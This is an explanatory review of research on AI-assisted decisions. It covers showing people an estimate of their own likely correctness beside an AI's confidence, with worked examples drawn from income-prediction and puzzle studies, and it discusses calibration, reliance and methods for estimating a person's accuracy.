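# Showing People an Estimate of Their Own Likely Correctness Beside an AI's Confidence

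## Why AI confidence alone does not tell a person whom to trust

In AI-assisted decisions, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. A side-by-side display shows that person two probabilities. The AI confidence is the probability the AI assigns to its own answer being right. The correctness estimate is a system's calculation of how likely this particular person is to be right on this particular case (research papers call it "human correctness likelihood"). In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built such a display and tested it on people who were guessing strangers' incomes. They added the correctness estimate because earlier interfaces that showed only the AI confidence had disappointing results.

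In the income task, a participant reads a short profile of a real survey respondent, with age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours, and guesses whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose the profile describes a married salesman of 42 who works 45 hours a week. The participant answers yes, and the AI answers no with 65% confidence. That confidence alone does not tell her whether to change her answer.

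Whether she should keep her answer or take the AI's depends on her own accuracy as well as the AI's 65% confidence. The question has only two answers, so when they disagree, either she or the AI is right. If she usually gets 80% of profiles like this one right, she should keep her answer. If she usually gets 55% right, the AI's answer is more likely to be right.

She does have her self-confidence, the probability she would report that her own answer is right, which in this case is 75%. Comparing her 75 with the AI's 65 makes sense only if both figures are well calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) explains the term with weather forecasts. A model is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which it gives an 80% chance of rain,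 and overconfident if it rains on only 70% of the days for which it gives a 90% chance. The same test applies to people. In an example from *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across many judgements is right on about 70% of them.

In the income study, the AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and Ma and colleagues chose the cases so that its confidence matched its accuracy. In each batch of twenty, ten cases had an average confidence of 60% and the AI got six of them right; the other ten averaged 80% and it got eight right. Participants could therefore take the AI's confidence at face value, but their own confidence may not have been as reliable.

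### Good and bad reliance

Combining a person with an AI can only help on complementary cases, those that only one of the two would get right. The salesman's profile is complementary because the two answers differ and one of them must be correct. A profile on which both would say no is not complementary, whatever the correct answer is. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on 70% of the cases and people working without it on 72.1%, but they were often right about the same profiles. Where the AI's recommendation was correct, unaided people also got about 80% right. On those averages, roughly six of the twenty cases were complementary for a typical participant. Only she would get about half of these right, and only the AI would get the other half right.

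Switching means changing one's first answer to the AI's after the two have disagreed. The agreement rate is a looser measure, the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation, whatever the person thought first. Someone whose final answers match the AI's on sixteen of twenty profiles has an agreement rate of 80%, even if she would have given fourteen of those answers without the AI. Ma and colleagues measured agreement and concede this weakness. In their data, unaided participants "agreed" with about 80% of the AI's correct recommendations without having seen them.

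Neither measure separates good decisions from bad ones. To do that, researchers count over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. If the salesman earns $60,000 and the participant switches to no, she has over-relied. If he earns $40,000 and she sticks with yes, she has under-relied. A high rate of switching does not by itself show over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI systems, the most common switch was from a wrong human guess to a correct AI answer. Fewer switches went from a right guess to a wrong AI answer, and only those counted as over-reliance.

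Studies count over-reliance differently, which matters when comparing their figures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half still use an older convention, which also counts a case as over-reliance when the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. Over-reliance rates calculated this way overstate the harm done by the advice, because the AI changed nothing in those cases.

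### What showing AI confidence did

One way to address both errors is to show the AI's confidence, so that people follow the AI when the number is high and doubt it when the number is low. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of this idea that later work often returns to. Its 72 participants answered the same $50,000 question. They switched to the AI's answer more often when the interface showed its confidence than when it did not (p = .035), and, as intended, they followed confident recommendations more often than less confident ones. However, their final decisions were no more accurate than when the confidence was hidden.

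According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the AI in this experiment was unsure about cases that people also found hard. Low AI confidence made participants rely on themselves when their own judgement was also poor, so being better at telling when to trust the AI did not make their decisions more accurate. The paper also describes a later study in which the AI hedged its answers in words. In that study too, people accepted the AI's answers less often but did not get more answers right.

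Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 as a baseline for their own designs. The 59 people who saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence made 72.0% of their decisions correctly, compared with 72.1% for the 59 who worked alone. People who saw the confidence figure agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Both of these studies used a simple AI and an income question. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on harder tasks. In one experiment, people answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The questions were chosen so that the AI was right six times out of ten. Twenty participants saw only the AI's answer, and another twenty also saw the probability it gave to each option. The group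 without probabilities scored 48.5%, and the group with them scored 47.0%.

The breakdown of those two scores shows that the people who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 35.0% of the time, against 27.5%. But they also accepted fewer of its correct answers, 55.0% against 62.5%. They were warier of the AI in general, but no better at telling when to be wary. With twenty people in a group, these differences could be due to chance, and so could the lack of any gain.

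A companion experiment with abstract visual puzzles had slightly more favorable results. The four groups with some form of AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The probability group scored highest, but no difference among the four was statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues then applied a mechanical rule to that group's responses, taking the AI's answer whenever the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough and the participant's answer otherwise. The rule would have scored 69.5%. They calculated this after the fact, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that the probabilities carried useful information that participants did not manage to use.

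Making an AI's confidence more accurate may not change how people use it. Nizri and colleagues compared an overconfident neural network with a calibrated version of it, in a rain forecasting task with 150 participants and a loan approval task with 175. Calibration made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions tracked the predictions. Decisions tracked the predictions more closely when the researchers also stretched the probabilities, to offset people's tendency to treat a stated 90% as something lower. However, the study measured how closely people followed the model, and people can follow a model more closely without making better decisions.

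*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites two other user studies in which better-calibrated confidence did not reliably improve decisions, along with a theoretical explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez. Confidence calibrated only on the AI's own inputs does not account for information that the person has and the AI lacks. The AI's 65% on the salesman is an average over everyone with a similar profile, and it does not reflect whether the participant spent ten years in sales.

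### Two faults in the display

Ma and colleagues blame these mixed results on two faults in the design.

A participant who sees only the AI's 65% confidence needs a fair idea of her own chances of being right to weigh it correctly. Ma and colleagues cite a good deal of psychology research suggesting that people often lack one. In a small check of their own, they also found no statistical relation between participants' reported confidence and their actual accuracy. This evidence is thin, because a small study can easily miss a moderate relation, and the paper describes the check in a few sentences and leaves the details to a supplement. It is a reason to distrust self-confidence as a stand-in for accuracy, but it falls well short of showing that self-confidence is worthless.

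People's confidence in their own answers still strongly influences whether they adopt the AI's. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own. Before seeing any advice, participants were right on 37.0% of the puzzles and rated their confidence at 3.66 on average. A five-point rating is not a probability, so these figures can't test calibration, but they suggest that participants didn't know how badly they were doing. Some of Ma and colleagues' participants also kept a wrong answer when the AI's answer was right and its confidence was high.

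The other fault would remain even if the AI's confidence were perfectly calibrated. Designs of this kind push people away from a doubtful AI without accounting for whether the person is even more likely to be wrong. Many use a confidence threshold. Ma and colleagues describe one interface that argues for the AI's second-choice answer when the AI's confidence drops below a set level, and another that gives people extra time to think when confidence is low. With a threshold of 70%, a common choice, either would nudge the participant away from the AI at 65%. In the income study, the AI got six of the ten low-confidence cases right. A participant who would get five of those ten right by herself would get one fewer right if she overruled the AI every time, as the design encourages her to do. The opposite error occurs at high confidence, when someone who would be right nine times in ten defers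 to an AI that is 80% sure.

Showing only the AI's confidence does more harm when people and the AI find the same cases hard. When people find easy what the AI finds hard, low AI confidence is a fairly good cue to trust oneself, and a confidence threshold is enough to decide whom to trust. Ma and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which unaided people did better on the cases the AI got wrong than on those it got right, and people and AI together outperformed either alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people and the AI found the same cases hard. An interface that shows only the AI's confidence does not show which situation applies, and the user usually has no other way to know.

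Ma and colleagues therefore proposed that a system estimate a person's chance of being right on the case at hand, based on how she would probably answer similar cases, and show that estimate beside the AI's confidence. They then tested, on the same income question, whether seeing both numbers helped people choose better between their own answer and the AI's.

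## When following the likelier party is the right rule

When a person sees an estimate of her own correctness beside the AI's confidence and she disagrees with the AI, the obvious rule is to go with whichever of them is more likely to be right on that case.

The same rule comes up in learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which a system either answers a case itself or hands it to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the system makes the fewest errors by deferring when the expert's chance of being right is higher than its own confidence. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the rule to several experts, and the system follows whoever is most likely to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets the expert's chance of being right change over time, and the rule uses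 the current chance. In these systems, software compares the chances and routes the case, whereas a person with a side-by-side display compares them herself.

### Why overlapping errors do not upset it

Call the person's chance of being right on a case p_H and the AI's chance p_A. Each of these includes the possibility that both are right, which has some probability b. The person alone is right with probability p_H − b, and the AI alone with probability p_A − b. Subtracting one from the other gives

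P(only the person is right) − P(only the AI is right) = (p_H − b) − (p_A − b) = p_H − p_A.

Because the overlap b cancels out, the party more likely to be right on a case is also more likely to be right when the two disagree, even if they tend to make the same mistakes.

The overlap between their errors does affect how lopsided the disagreements are. Suppose p_H is 0.6, p_A is 0.8, and the errors are independent. Only the person is right in 12% of such cases and only the AI in 32%, so they disagree in 44%, and the person is right in 12 of those 44, or 27%. If their errors overlap as much as possible, she is never right in a disagreement. If they overlap as little as possible, she is right in a third of them. The display shows 60% in all of these situations, which is easy to misread because once she knows that the AI disagrees with her, her chance of being right is between zero and 33%.

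### How much there is to gain

Suppose that on half of the cases the person is right 90% of the time and the AI 70%, and on the other half she is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. Either one alone scores 75%. Following the likelier party gives 90% on the first half and 80% on the second, or 85% overall. In general, the gain over the AI alone is the person's average lead on the cases where she is likelier to be right, multiplied by the share of cases where that is true. Here she leads by 20 points on half of the cases, so the gain is 10 points.

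In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. People and the AI disagreed on about a third of the cases. Only the AI was right on 21% of all cases, and only the person on 13%, so always siding with the AI in a disagreement would have been correct about 62% of the time. Someone who always picked the right side would have scored about 13 percentage points above the AI. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where they were right. On these rounded averages, they settled only about half of their disagreements correctly.

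If the AI is likelier than the person to be right on every case, the rule amounts to always following the AI, and the person's figure adds nothing to an instruction to do so. The visual puzzles used by Cohen and colleagues came close to this. Each puzzle has a missing panel and eight candidates to fill it. Twenty participants working without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. For each of the other groups, Cohen and colleagues selected ten puzzles so that the AI was right on six. A participant who copied the AI every time would have scored 60%, about the same as the best of the four groups with AI support. With an average gap that wide, the AI's figure would have been higher than the person's on nearly every puzzle.

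The best score in that study nevertheless beat the AI by 9.5 points. It came from the mechanical rule that Cohen and colleagues call selective automation, which kept the participant's answer only when the AI's top two probabilities were close. They set the threshold at a gap of 10 percentage points before they looked at participants' performance. The rule accepted 95.0% of the AI's correct answers, while the twenty participants whose answers it reused had accepted 75.8%. It corrected 31.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for the participants.

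In a set of ten puzzles, the rule gained a little over one correct answer by accepting the AI's correct advice more often than the participants did, and lost about a quarter of one by overruling its wrong advice less often. The rule's advantage over the AI came from puzzles where the AI's top two answers were close and the participant found the right one.

The rule did this without any estimate of the participant's accuracy, since the AI's low confidence was enough to identify those puzzles. The result is tentative because it rests on only ten puzzles, and two or three of them could account for most of the gain. The participants had also seen the AI's answer and probabilities before giving the answers the rule kept, so those answers were not independent of the AI.

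### When the person can be ahead at all

There is a limit on how often the person's figure can truthfully be higher than the AI's. For the married salesman of 42, the AI answers no with 65% confidence. If that figure is exactly right, 65% of all people with his profile earn $50,000 or less. Someone who knows only the profile is then right 65% of the time if she answers no and 35% of the time if she answers yes. If she mixes the two answers, her accuracy falls in between, so she cannot do better than 65% from the profile alone.

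The same argument applies to every profile. If the AI's confidence were exactly right for each case given its inputs, nobody using only those inputs could be right more often than the AI, however experienced they were. A display that gave the participant 80% on the salesman would then be wrong. Her figure can be accurate and higher than the AI's confidence only if that confidence is right merely on average, or if she knows something the AI does not.

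Following the likelier party can be a mistake if the AI's confidence is right only on average and not for the particular case. Suppose two kinds of profile are equally common, and the AI answers no with 65% confidence for both. In the first kind, 90% of people earn $50,000 or less, and in the second only 40% do. The AI is right on 65% of these profiles overall, so its confidence is well calibrated, but it is right on only 40% of the second kind. A person who recognises the second kind and answers yes is right 60% of the time, 20 points more often than the AI. The display would still show 60% for her and 65% for the AI, so if she followed the higher figure she would give up the better answer.

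In the income study by Ma and colleagues, any advantage participants had over the AI must have been of this kind, because both had the same information about each stranger. The AI was a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each attribute and can miss what a particular combination implies. Its confidence matched its accuracy only across batches of ten cases, so it could have been too high on some profiles and too low on others.

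In many real settings the person has information the AI lacks. A doctor examines the patient, for example, while the model has only the chart. An estimate of her correctness based on similar past cases partly reflects this, because a doctor who learns a lot from examinations will have a good record, but it cannot include what she noticed in this patient. Suppose the estimate for a certain kind of case is 60%. She might notice something decisive in one case in five and always be right then, but guess in the other four and be right half the time. If the AI is right in 80% of both sorts of case, following the likelier party means always accepting the AI's answer and scoring 80%. If she kept her own answer only when she had noticed something decisive, the pair would score 84%. The estimate is therefore a reasonable default for her ordinary judgements, but a poor one when she has a specific reason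 to disagree.

### Two good figures can still give a bad comparison

The argument so far assumes that both figures are accurate for the case at hand. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered the case where each party's probabilities are only well calibrated on their own. They proved that any fixed rule for combining the two probabilities into one answer must either follow the same party essentially every time or, in some settings, do worse than the less accurate party. Following the more confident party and averaging the two probabilities can both fail in this way.

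Twenty invented cases show how this can happen.

| Number of cases | Person | AI | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% confident, right | 80% confident, right | Right |
| 3 | 80% confident, wrong | 60% confident, right | Wrong |
| 3 | 60% confident, right | 80% confident, wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | 60% confident, wrong | 60% confident, wrong | Wrong |

The person is right on 12 of the 15 cases where she is 80% confident and on 3 of the 5 where she is 60% confident, so she is perfectly calibrated. The AI is perfectly calibrated too. Each is right on 15 of the 20 cases, but following the more confident of the two gives the right answer on only 12.

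This does not contradict the subtraction above. Her 80% is accurate across all the cases where she reports it, but on the three where the AI reports 60%, her true chance of being right is zero. A side-by-side display is reliable only if each figure stays accurate once the other is known. A designer can check this by collecting the cases where the display showed, say, 80% for the person and 60% for the AI, and counting how often each was right. This requires data in which both have answered the same cases and the correct answers are known. Peng and colleagues argue that without such data, or some assurance that the two err independently, no rule comes with a guarantee.

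Their theorem proves that failures of this kind are possible, but not how common they are. The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain. Following that party is then always safe, so one of the two can make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. The doctor who overrules the AI only when she has seen something decisive is doing this.

### Alignment with the person's own confidence

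Most people using an AI aren't shown an estimate of their own likely correctness, and they weigh the AI's confidence against their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that this can fail even for a rational person with a well-calibrated AI. They treat both confidences as probabilities that the answer is yes, and they assume that a rational person leans further toward yes when either probability rises.

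The following made-up example has four equally common situations. Each cell gives the share of cases in which yes is the correct answer.

| | AI puts yes at 40% | AI puts yes at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Person leans toward no | 60% | 30% |
| Person leans toward yes | 20% | 90% |

The AI is calibrated, because the columns average 40% and 60%. The person's leaning also carries some information, since yes is correct more often when she leans toward it (55% against 45%). The best policy is to answer yes in the top left and bottom right cells and no in the other two, which is right 75% of the time. But this means saying yes when she and the AI both lean toward no, then switching to no when one of them becomes more favourable, which no sensible person would do. If she responds sensibly to both figures, the best she can do is say yes only when both lean toward yes, which is right 70% of the time.

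Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence aligned with the person's if such reversals never happen, meaning the true chance of yes never falls when one or both confidences rise. They proved that a sensible policy can be optimal under perfect alignment, and that otherwise the loss is at most proportional to the alignment error. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the loss is at most 2.5 times that error. An error of 0.02 therefore limits the loss to five percentage points of accuracy, while an error of 0.4, the largest reversal in the table, gives a limit of 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

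Their remedy is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the table, the AI would then report 60% and 30% to a person leaning toward no, and 20% and 90% to one leaning toward yes. This method builds the person's view into the AI's figure, whereas a side-by-side display leaves that figure unchanged and adds a second one.

The same paper analysed 15,063 existing judgements by 471 people on four tasks, including the $50,000 income question. Alignment was worst on the income question, where the largest reversal was about 0.30. It was nearly perfect on recognising American cities in photographs, the only task on which people with the AI's advice outperformed the AI alone. This evidence is weak because there are only four tasks and they differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask readers to treat it cautiously. But it suggests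 that Ma and colleagues tested their display on a question where AI confidence is unusually hard to use.

### Testing alignment with a card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed up with an experiment on 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. She stated her confidence, saw the AI's probability that the card was red, and could then change her mind. The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design.

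The researchers varied alignment by skewing which cards participants saw. In the poorly aligned group, they skewed the visible cards toward the AI's probability, so if the pile held more red cards than that probability implied, participants saw too many black ones. The largest alignment error in this group was 0.20, compared with 0.10 and 0.06 in two better-aligned groups. Among participants whose first guess was not the more likely colour, those in the better-aligned groups ended up choosing the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often.

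That is a large effect, but the design probably accounts for a good part of it. When the skewed cards misled a participant in the poorly aligned group, the AI's confidence figure often erred in the same direction, so seeing it was unlikely to correct her mistake. The best score a rational player could get barely differed between the groups, so it does not explain the gap.

A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison. Its participants saw cards skewed in the same way as in the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities with data from 302 other players. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Participants then made the better final guess about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been right or wrong, though the evidence was strong only when it had been right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer recalibration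 to bring a bigger gain, but they have not yet shown this.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience when to trust the AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, compared how much a decision-maker loses while learning the best policy. Without alignment, she may have to learn separately what to do for every combination of her own confidence and the AI's. With four levels of her confidence and ten of the AI's, there are 40 combinations, and someone judging twenty profiles would not see at least half of them. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence, and answer yes when the AI's confidence is above the cut-off.

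To test this, Corvelo Benz and colleagues replayed the card game and the four earlier tasks with learning algorithms in place of people. The algorithms that looked for cut-offs lost less than one that treated each combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The income question was again the exception, because the chance of yes did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. The algorithms were also told the correct answer after every decision, but many decision-makers are not. A loan officer, for example, never finds out whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid.

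## Estimating one person's chance of being right on one case

The most direct way to estimate how likely a participant is to be right about the salesman would be to look up her record on profiles like his. She has no such record when she starts, and building one would take more decisions than most people would sit through. Ma and colleagues (2023) instead fitted a small model to each participant's decisions and used it to predict what she would have answered on older cases. They relied on cognitive science research suggesting that people handle a new problem much as they handled similar ones. If so, someone who does well on similar cases will probably do well on this one.

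### From twenty decisions to one figure

The participant first judges 20 profiles without AI advice and without being told which answers were right. The software then fits a decision tree to her answers. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a profile, such as whether the person is married or has more than 12 years of education, and each path ends in a prediction of her answer. Ma and colleagues used the default settings of a common software library. With those settings, a tree normally keeps adding questions until it reproduces all 20 answers, including any mistake she made by misreading a profile.

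She can then correct this. The system turns the tree into a list of if-then rules, such as "if married and more than 12 years of education, then over $50,000", and shows it to her along with her 20 decisions. She can add, delete or change rules. A "check" button shows how many of her decisions a rule contradicts and whether it conflicts with another rule. The original tree still covers any profile her rules leave out.

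When a new profile comes up, the system finds the ten most similar profiles in the AI's training data, which holds the attributes and real incomes of about 34,000 survey respondents. It applies her rules to those ten and checks the predicted answers against the real incomes. Ma and colleagues chose ten as a compromise, because more neighbours would include people quite unlike the salesman and fewer would make the result unstable.

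The share of neighbours that her rules get right would already be an estimate. Ma and colleagues adjust it so that close neighbours count more than distant ones:

estimate = average over the ten neighbours of [w × r + (1 − w) × 50%], where w = 2 / (2 + distance)

Here r is 100% if her rules get the neighbour right and 0% if they get it wrong. The distance is the straight-line distance between the two profiles written as lists of numbers. An identical profile has a weight w of 1 and counts in full. A very distant one has a weight near 0 and counts as about 50%, whether the rules got it right or wrong.

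Suppose her rules get eight of the ten neighbours right and all ten are at distance 2. Then w is 2/4, or one half. Each neighbour her rules get right counts as 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, and each one they get wrong counts as 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 50% = 25%. The average of eight 75s and two 25s is 65%, so the display shows 65% even though her rules were right 80% of the time.

### The pull towards 50%

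The AI's figure comes straight from the logistic regression, with no similar adjustment towards 50%. If the AI is 70% confident about the salesman, the participant's raw 80% is higher than the AI's figure, but the adjusted 65% is lower. At distance 2, even a participant whose rules get all ten neighbours right receives only 75%, which is below the figure for an AI that is 80% confident.

When the neighbours are all equally far away, the adjustment can only favour the AI. On a question with two answers, the AI recommends the one it gives the higher probability, so its confidence is never below 50%. Moving the participant's figure towards 50% can therefore put it below the AI's confidence but never above. A raw share below 50% does rise, for instance from 30% to 40% at distance 2, but it stays below 50%. If her rules get more than half of the neighbours right, the adjustment can raise her figure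 only when distance reduces the weight of the wrong ones more, on average, than that of the right ones. For example, eight right answers on identical profiles and two wrong ones at distance 2 would raise her figure from 80% to 85%.

The pull is probably weaker on most profiles than in the worked example. Ma and colleagues took the constant 2 from the median distance between any two profiles in the training data, so distance 2 is typical of two people picked at random. The ten nearest out of 34,000 will usually be much closer. At a distance of 0.5, the raw 80% becomes 74%. The pull is strongest on unusual profiles, which have few close neighbours. Ma and colleagues say other constants may work better and leave the question to future work.

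Some pull towards 50% is also justified, because her rules only approximate how she decides, so the raw share overstates the evidence about her. Suppose the rules predict her answer 80% of the time, and her departures from them have nothing to do with whether they are right. If the rules are right on 80% of similar cases, she is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so the adjusted 65% would be closer to the truth than the raw 80%. However, 50% is an odd figure to pull towards when unaided participants averaged 72%. Pulling estimates based on little evidence towards that average instead would still be cautious, but would favour the AI less.

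### What the figure measures in a disagreement

Similar profiles tend to trigger the same rule. If her rules predict yes for all ten neighbours of the salesman, then "eight right" means that eight of the ten earned more than $50,000. Any other participant whose rules predict yes for all ten would get the same figure. In such cases the estimate is a second forecast of the salesman's income, made from ten similar records instead of from the regression. If the AI predicts no and her figure is higher than the AI's confidence, the ten records and the regression support opposite answers. That can be useful, but few participants would guess that "your chance of being right" means a second forecast.

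The estimate also applies to the answer her rules predict, which may differ from the one she has in mind. If the rules predict yes with an estimate of 80% and she is thinking no, her answer has only about a 20% chance of being right. The display can't correct for this because it appears before she answers.

### Two small tests

In one of two studies they ran before using the estimate, Ma and colleagues had 20 people from a university judge the 20 profiles and then edit a model of their own decisions. Ten edited a decision tree and ten edited a list of rules. Seven of the ten with the tree said it could not represent how they decided. One of them said he sometimes started from age and sometimes from education. Three found the tree hard to read. The people with the rules found them easier to read and closer to their thinking, so Ma and colleagues kept the rules. That choice rests on opinions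 from interviews with ten people per editor.

The other study tested the estimates themselves. Thirty people recruited online judged 20 profiles, edited their rules, and then judged 20 more profiles without any AI.

The model predicted 77.5% of their later decisions before they edited it and 80.7% afterwards. The improvement was not statistically significant, and Ma and colleagues suspect that the tree was already close enough to leave people little to change. Unaided participants in the later main experiment got 72.1% of their second batch of profiles right, so a forecaster who knew every correct answer and assumed that people always give it would have predicted only about 72% of their decisions. Compared with that, a tree fitted to 20 answers does fairly well. This result measures how well the tree predicts which answer a person gives on a single case, but a correctness estimate has to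 predict whether that answer is right, which is harder.

The correlation between each person's average estimate and their actual accuracy was 0.482. A system that gave each participant one fixed figure for all 20 cases could achieve the same correlation, so this result doesn't show whether the estimate can distinguish the cases a person is more likely to get right from those they are less likely to get right. With 30 people, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.72. Measured accuracy is also noisy, because a score out of 20 varies by about ten percentage points by chance.

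The third result comes closest to what the display has to do, since it tests the comparison on single cases. Ma and colleagues found that the party with the higher figure was right in 76.4% of the complementary cases. The usual confidence threshold, set at 70%, sorted 66.7% correctly, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. Each participant had about six complementary cases, of which the estimate sorted roughly four and a half correctly and the threshold four. Every participant judged the same 20 profiles, and a different 20 might give a different gap. Ma and colleagues say the improvement is not very large.

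None of these results shows whether the estimates are calibrated, and the rule of following whoever is more likely to be right depends on that. The 600 unaided decisions in the second study would have been enough for a rough check.

### Other ways to estimate it, and the data they need

The 2023 method needs little from the person and a lot from the archive. Other methods divide the burden differently.

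| Method | Data about this person | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fitted to her decisions | About 20 unaided decisions, plus editing | Many past cases with correct answers |
| Her record by topic | Right and wrong answers in each topic | None |
| A model of many people, narrowed to her | One or more of her answers | Many people's decisions on the same task |
| A routing system that learns as it goes | Results of the cases it sent her | Correct answers soon after each decision |
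| Adjusted self-confidence | Her stated confidence on each case | Past confidence ratings with correct answers |
| Knowledge tracing | Her answers to earlier questions | Many students' answer histories |

*AI, Take the Wheel* recommends the simplest of these, which is to highlight questions where the AI is confident and the user has struggled with the topic before. This suits quizzes, which have natural topics. But it treats the user as equally good at every question within a topic, so it gives little information about her chance of being right on a single question.

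A model that learns from many people can get more out of a short record of one person's decisions. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) models how people predict whether a patient has diabetes. Its method uses many people's unaided decisions to learn a range of ways people weigh the patient's attributes. For a newcomer, it assumes the average. Once she has answered a case on her own, it discards every weighting that would have produced a different answer. The method predicted people's decisions more accurately than rival models, even with limited training data. For estimating correctness, it has an advantage over the rules because it takes account of the answer she gave.

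*Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the population as a mixture of types of decision-maker, who differ in how they judge cases and in how much a mistake matters to them. Given a new person's decision, the model estimates how likely each type is to have produced it. It learns from decisions that people made with AI advice, which any organisation using such a tool already collects. These data don't include people's unaided judgement, so the model has to infer it. Both models also predict what a person will decide, so a designer would still have to score those predictions against known answers, as Ma and colleagues did.

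Learning-to-defer systems can learn a person's accuracy as results come in. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), experts may join or leave, and the system learns only about the option it picks, so its estimate stays poor for anyone it seldom asks. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) includes one method that models each expert separately and another that uses a single model for all of them. A separate model reflects only that expert but starts with no data, while a shared model can use data from the other experts. The system in that paper also learns to correct an expert's answer before using it, so an expert who always guesses too high can be very useful, even though an estimate of how often she is right would be low.

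### Adjusting self-reported confidence

A system could also start from the person's reported confidence and correct it. If she is right on only 60% of the cases where she reports 75% confidence, the display would show 60% the next time she reports 75%. This requires her to answer before she sees the AI's advice, and *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) points out that this may not suit settings that need quick, one-step decisions. The system also needs many past answers at each level of confidence, and 20 decisions would leave only a few per level.

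Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, dealt with this by fitting one correction curve for everybody. They collected answers from three to five people on each of 1,586 questions, on subjects from reading comprehension to spotting deception, and compared them with GPT-5-mini's. The curve converts each level of stated confidence into the share of answers at that level that were right, and it never falls as stated confidence rises. A person who is usually right when she reports 90% confidence gets the same correction as one who is usually wrong at 90%. The best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

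That study was far too small to detect a difference of 0.4 points. The method also had little room to help, because the AI was about 19 points more accurate than the majority of its human raters, and people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose questions that gave people a better chance. The majority answer of three unaided people was right on 62.5% of 3,957 questions, and the language model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. One of the paper's methods fitted two regressions, one to predict whether the people would be right and one to predict whether the AI would. Both used the people's confidence and the AI's, so each prediction took the other party's confidence into account, as Peng and colleagues' theorem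 requires.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they kept whichever rule for choosing between the human and AI answers did best on the test questions, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. The confidence scores were too weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher on the right one 73% of the time, and agreement among the three people was higher on the right one 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A correction curve cannot fix this because it changes the scores without changing their order.

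This is strong evidence against relying on a general correction of confidence, but Shi and colleagues did not test a personal one. They pooled their raters and used eight very different sets of questions. Someone who judges the same kind of case every day might have a much more informative record.

### Predicting human error with language models

Education researchers have long worked on nearly the same problem. In knowledge tracing, a model predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly from her past answers. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a data set for this task, contains much more detail than 20 yes-or-no decisions. For each past question, it includes the text, the skills needed, the student's exact answer, the hints she used and whether she looked up the solution first.

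Language models can help when a person's record is short. Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025), in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, combined students' histories and the text of the questions into one passage and trained a language model to predict what comes next. It beat earlier neural networks, and did so by a wide margin on questions and students it had not seen before. By contrast, Abboud (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, found that small specialised models predicted students' answers more accurately than language models and cost far less to run. The two papers used different models and data, so their findings may not conflict. Together they suggest that a general chatbot is no substitute for a model trained on the task.

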